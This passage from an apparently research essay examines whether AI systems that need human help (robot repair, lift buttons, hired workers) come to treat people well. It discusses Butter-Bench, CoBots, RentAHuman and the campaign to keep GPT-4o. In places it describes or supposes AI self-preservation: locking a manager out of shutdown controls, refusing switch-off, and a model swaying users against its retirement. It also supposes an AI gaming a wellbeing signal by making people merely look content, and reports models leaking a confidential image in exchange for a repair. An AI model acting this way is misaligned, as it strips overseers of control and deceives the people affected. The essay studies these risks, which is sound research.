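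In a harder version of the task, the possessor had to carry food along a corridor and judge its partner's energy from outward expressions. It learned to read these by comparing its own expressions with its own energy. The pair survived for about 350 steps when the possessor could only perceive its partner's state, about 2,100 when its drive was linked to its partner's, and 2,600 to 2,800 with both.

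Another simulation comes closest to modeling repair. Two agents move around an open field, and each can find food, eat it or pass it on. An agent whose energy falls too low can't move until its partner feeds it, and random accidents can disable either one. Each therefore sometimes needs the other's help, whatever its drives include. Even so, they learned to help each other only when their drives were linked. In the food-sharing task, the possessor also helped its partner when their drives were linked, although it never needed food from the partner.

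Needing a partner and being built to share its condition are therefore separate things, and in these simulations only the second led to help. The result may not hold for an AI that plans to keep running for years, however. If we ignore the slightly lower weight these agents gave to later rewards, the rewards over a run of T steps add up to

β(D_0 − D_T),

because all the intermediate terms cancel. The total depends on how hungry the agent was at the beginning and end, and a long run earns no more than a short one. These agents had almost no reason to keep the run going, so they had little reason to value a partner who could rescue them. An AI with goals that take years to achieve would have such a reason.

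Linking an AI's drive to people's wellbeing could protect people whose work it doesn't need, such as the retired couple with no connection to chip plants. This protection wouldn't automatically end when robots took over repairs. But the AI would have to judge how people were doing, and if its drive depended on that judgement, it could reduce the drive by making people look content instead of helping them. Yoshida and Man's possessor couldn't do this because it could change its partner's expression only by feeding the partner. An AI that shared people's distress might still refuse to let them switch it off, especially if it believed they would be worse off without it.

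### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have varied only whether an AI needs people for repair. A real robot with a failing charger needs someone to fix it, but we can't tell what difference that need makes without comparing it to an otherwise identical robot that doesn't need help.

A simple experiment could have a model schedule deliveries for a warehouse over a simulated year while the servers it runs on fail at a steady rate. In one version, four technicians replace the failed parts. In the other, a machine replaces the parts at the same speed and cost, and the same four technicians maintain the building's lifts. Both versions include the technicians because a model might behave differently just from reading about people. The experimenters would tell the model to keep deliveries on time and would not mention survival.

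In both versions, the agent would also read that its manager is considering replacing it. The manager shouldn't have decided yet, because an agent that is certain to be replaced next week won't need people to repair it next month, even if it depends on them now.

The experiment would then have to test how the agent treated people. The agent might notice a dangerous fault in the room where the technicians work, and have to delay some deliveries to warn them. It might be able to spend part of its budget on making their shifts easier, with no effect on the repairs. It might also find that it could lock the manager out of the shutdown controls. The researchers would have to report these results separately, since an agent could protect its technicians and still lock out the manager.

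A planning agent would be more likely to warn the technicians when it needed them, but it would have much the same reason to lock out the manager in both versions. An agent that was considerate out of habit would warn the technicians equally often in both. The researchers could introduce the repair machine halfway through the year to see whether the agent still treats the technicians well once it no longer needs them. They could also give the technicians the shutdown controls, so that the people the agent needs for repairs could also shut it down.

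The experiment would need many runs and many wordings, given how much a single sentence about a game seemed to change GPT-4o's behaviour. If needing people raised the rate of some action from 10% to 20%, researchers would need about 200 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They should also ask some copies of the agent whether deliveries could continue without the technicians, because an agent can't act on its need for them if it hasn't worked out that it needs them. The DECIDE-SIM agent's belief that 16 units was too little for the rest of the game suggests that some models would get this wrong.

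Newer models might detect that the situation is a test and behave better than they otherwise would. This would make the absolute rates hard to interpret, but it would affect the comparison between the two versions less if the model was equally likely to detect the test in both. Cost shouldn't be much of an obstacle, since Mohammadi and Yavari paid less than $30 for all 570 of their runs.

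## Robots and software agents that already need human help

Until somebody runs that experiment, the closest evidence comes from machines that people already help. A robot may be considerate towards its helpers because engineers programmed it to be, or because a language model learned the habit in training. People may also have their own reasons to keep a machine running, regardless of how it behaves.

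### CoBots and the lift button

The CoBots were wheeled robots that ran errands in buildings at Carnegie Mellon University. They delivered messages, moved objects between rooms and escorted visitors to meetings. They could find their own way around, but they had no arms, so they couldn't open a door or press a lift button. To change floors, a CoBot went to the lift and asked whoever was there to press the buttons and hold the doors. *The 1,000-km Challenge* (Biswas and Veloso, 2016) reports that four CoBots travelled 1,006 km between May 2011 and November 2014, in 3,199 deployments totalling about 1,280 hours.

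In *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (2010), Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso called this relationship symbiotic because the robot did things for people and they helped it in return. They assigned penalties to situations that a visitor would dislike, such as arriving late for a meeting or having to answer the robot's questions, so that the robot could choose the plan with the lowest penalty. The robot asked for help when its estimated chance of doing something by itself fell below a threshold, so it always asked for help with doors, which it had no chance of opening.

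Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, surveyed 50 people to decide what the robot should do when nobody was at the lift. Willingness to help depended on whether the person was in a meeting, how recently the robot had asked and how often it asked each week. People also disliked unnecessary trips. If they walked to the lift and found nobody else there, 69% said they would help again within eight hours, but only 47% would if somebody had turned up who could have pressed the button.

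The planner combined these preferences with the robot's own travel costs. Leaving out unnecessary trips and helpers who don't know what to do, the expected cost of trying a particular office is

T + α(A + wH) + (1 − αw)F.

The robot calculates a total penalty for each office and goes to the one with the lowest. The total covers the robot's journey to the office, the interruption to the person there, that person's walk to the lift, and the possibility of failing to get help. It also depends on how likely it is that somebody is there and that they agree to help.

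Suppose two people are in their offices, each has a 90% chance of agreeing, and F is 20 (all the costs here are invented). The nearer person is busy, so T and H are both 1 and A is 6. The other is free but further away, so T and H are both 3 and A is 1. The total is lower for the free person (8.7) than for the busy one (9.9), so the robot makes the longer journey. If A were 0 for both, the totals would be 7.7 for the free person and 3.9 for the busy one, and the robot would interrupt the busy person.

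Needing help gives the robot a reason to look for someone who will agree, but not a reason to care how much trouble the request causes them. CoBot takes that trouble into account only because Rosenthal and Veloso included it in the formula, as A. They did this because they wanted people to remain willing to help for months or years. An AI that planned that far ahead might work out for itself that it should limit the trouble it causes, but CoBot's formula covers only the current request.

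In the first trial, the robot waited at the lift for help. It completed 66 tasks that involved changing floors and waited about a minute on average, although people normally used the lifts only once every 5 to 10 minutes. Many of the people there had come to look at the robot or were following it. By the second trial the novelty had worn off, and the robot waited an average of 190 seconds before it went to look for someone in an office. In simulations, a robot that went straight to the offices almost always found help within three minutes, but it interrupted somebody every time. Waiting at the lift first halved the number of office visits on the busier floor and cut it by 20% on the quieter one.

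How a robot asks can affect how much people help, too. A guide robot in another project also relied on visitors to work the lift. *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance* (2016) found that visitors helped more when the robot told them what it couldn't do, but not when it told them what it intended to do.

*A Humanoid Robot Asks Humans for Help to Navigate Elevators*, by Arlt, Reister and colleagues, describes a newer robot that operates the lift itself when it can and asks people only when it can't. The CoBot formula would do little to make such a robot avoid inconveniencing people, because it counts only the trouble caused by asking for help. Under that formula, a robot that never had to ask could block a corridor without penalty.

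### A low battery in Butter-Bench

Language models can also control robots without anyone writing a formula for how to treat people. In *Butter-Bench* (2025), Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues at the company Andon Labs put six models in charge of a small wheeled robot with a tray and no arms. The robot had to find and deliver butter in an office. Each model had five attempts at each of five shorter tasks that made up the job, and five at the whole delivery.

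Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, completing 40% of its attempts, while people who steered the same robot using a web page averaged 95%. In one task, the person waiting for the butter had left their desk, and no model noticed and asked where they were. Newer models may do better.

One episode in the study happened by accident during early development. The robot's battery was running low, its charging dock had malfunctioned, and the model controlling the robot, Claude Sonnet 3.5, kept receiving the same instruction to redock. At first, the model reported that docking had failed and the battery was at 19%, and suggested that a person check the dock.

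By about the twentieth round, it was filling pages with jokes and fake error messages. It wrote that it had become conscious and quoted the computer that refuses to obey an astronaut in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It diagnosed itself with "docking anxiety" and wrote a musical about its failure to dock, to the tune of "Memory" from *Cats*. It also called for an exorcist, a therapist and a theatre critic. The published log contains no threats or attempts to bargain.

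The model's increasingly wild language may have come from repeated failure rather than fear of running out of power. The battery reading was 19% in both the first and twenty-fifth rounds, so the danger was not obviously growing, but the number of failed attempts at the same instruction was. The model might have written similar comedy after 25 failed attempts to send an email with a full battery, but nobody tested this. The researchers could not reproduce the episode with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis after each failure.

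The episode prompted Sharrock and colleagues to test whether a model would misbehave to get a repair. They let the battery run low, led the model to believe that the charger was broken, and offered to fix it if the model did something it shouldn't. For example, they asked for a picture of a laptop showing a confidential list of staff about to lose their jobs. This resembles the earlier case of a company that controls an AI's repairs and tells it to deceive customers.

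Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture, perhaps because it didn't understand that the document was confidential. GPT-5 declined to read out or share what was on the screen but described exactly where the laptop was. Sharrock and colleagues don't report making the same request with a charged battery and a working dock, so we can't tell whether the offer of a repair affected the models' responses.

### Software agents that hire people

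Unlike a CoBot, which had to rely on goodwill, a software agent can pay for help if somebody gives it a budget. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026 with the slogan "Robots need your body", lets AI agents hire people for physical tasks. People list their skills and location, and agents can find and book them. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* described the site as probably a joke. Semafor reported later that month that the site had more than 11,000 job ads, including one that offered $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington. An agent helping to run a convention had noticed that beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more.

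It is hard to tell how many of the employers are AI agents. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 listings that were public on 20 February. About two thirds came through the ordinary web page, and the other 99 through channels meant for software. A person can also use those channels, so the 99 listings didn't necessarily come from agents acting alone, and some of the rest may have come from agents operating the web page. The site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, which left workers with no reliable way to know who was employing them.

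*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) covers 779 task listings from 31 May, with 778 from RentAHuman and one from two rival sites combined. More than half had already been cancelled. The platforms' labels attributed 676 listings to people, 72 to agents or bots, and the rest to "other". These labels come from users or the platforms, and don't show who designed a task, supervised it or benefited from it.

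In the cases described so far, a person or company seems to have supplied the money and the overall goal. The convention's agent apparently decided by itself that more beer was needed, but somebody had given it the job of helping to run the convention. RentAHuman's profile on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator mentions an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat and data collection for AI and robotics companies. Mehta and Deshkumar's clearest evidence of abuse was of people using the site's software to automate fraud, such as creating accounts in bulk. They found only suggestive evidence of agents hiring people in ways the agents' owners hadn't approved.

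Payment can replace much of the consideration that the CoBot planner needed. An agent that advertises a job doesn't have to work out whom it would inconvenience, because busy people can ignore the advertisement. It also has little reason to keep any particular worker happy if many others want the job. The listings that Mehta and Deshkumar studied offered 12,049 places at a median price of $25 per worker and had attracted 50,953 applications, about four for each place.

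The price doesn't always compensate people for the burdens of the work. YeckehZaare found that 30.9% of listings asked workers to prove their identity, and some required them to use a personal account or submit to repeated checks. Of the listings labelled as coming from agents or bots, 75.0% required physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55.3% of those labelled human. But the agent and bot listings came from only 20 displayed names, and YeckehZaare treats the difference as a hypothesis.

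Workers may also go unpaid. The site holds the money until a task is finished, but a reporter who looked for work there for two days earned nothing, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). Either Mehta or Deshkumar followed an Instagram page as a listing asked and sent proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, warns against generalising from these early measurements until researchers have repeated them on other platforms and at other times.

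No agent in these accounts hires someone to repair the hardware it runs on, but the accounts suggest that an AI with a budget could hire people for simple labour without caring about them, and without their knowing what the job was for. Hiring a chip engineer would be harder, because few people could do the work and the engineer would probably ask more questions.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

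People sometimes try to keep an AI running without being paid to. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users protested under hashtags such as #keep4o, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. According to OpenAI (2026), some subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

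OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. If that figure counts all ChatGPT users, the share among paying subscribers was higher, since only they had regained access. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, businesses and schools could use the model in customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, and developers could still build it into their own products.

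The campaigners had different reasons for wanting the model back. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found signs of personal attachment, such as treating the model as a companion, in 402 (27%). Others complained about losing a tool they relied on for work, or objected that OpenAI had taken away their choice of model. In 93 posts, people expressed both attachment and practical reliance. Grief over a lost companion is therefore too simple a description of the whole campaign, though *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets it that way, based on research on attachment to AI companions.

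People can want to keep a system whether or not it is good for them. One subscriber might ask for GPT-4o back because it helps her finish a novel, and another because it agrees with everything he says. A company that counts complaints and cancelled subscriptions can't easily tell these reasons apart. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the model's style as people-pleasing, which could make users fond of it without improving their lives. In Lo and Zhao's terms, a company that restored models because users were attached to them would be targeting inaccurately, unless users were attached to the models that benefited them.

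The posts show that many people wanted GPT-4o back, and OpenAI's account confirms that this influenced its decision. The posts alone can't show whether the model benefited its users, and the campaign doesn't show that it harmed them. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) raises the possibility that when people are attached to a system, companies will keep it longer than is technically best. The campaign kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months, but OpenAI could still retire it whenever the company chose.

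OpenAI said that feedback from the campaign also directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality and new settings for warmth and enthusiasm. This is a form of selection, in which features that people become attached to can spread to new models even after the original is gone.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites one researcher's warning that a model trained to respond closely to people's emotions can influence them to oppose its retirement. The model could have this effect without aiming for it. There seems to be no published evidence that GPT-4o tried to organise opposition to its own retirement. To support that claim, researchers would need to show, for example, that it was more likely to encourage users to campaign when it had information that it would soon be retired.

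Three days before GPT-4o's retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that some users were trying to build their own replacements for it (*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). A replacement that only imitated GPT-4o's manner might satisfy the people who missed it, but it wouldn't keep GPT-4o itself running.
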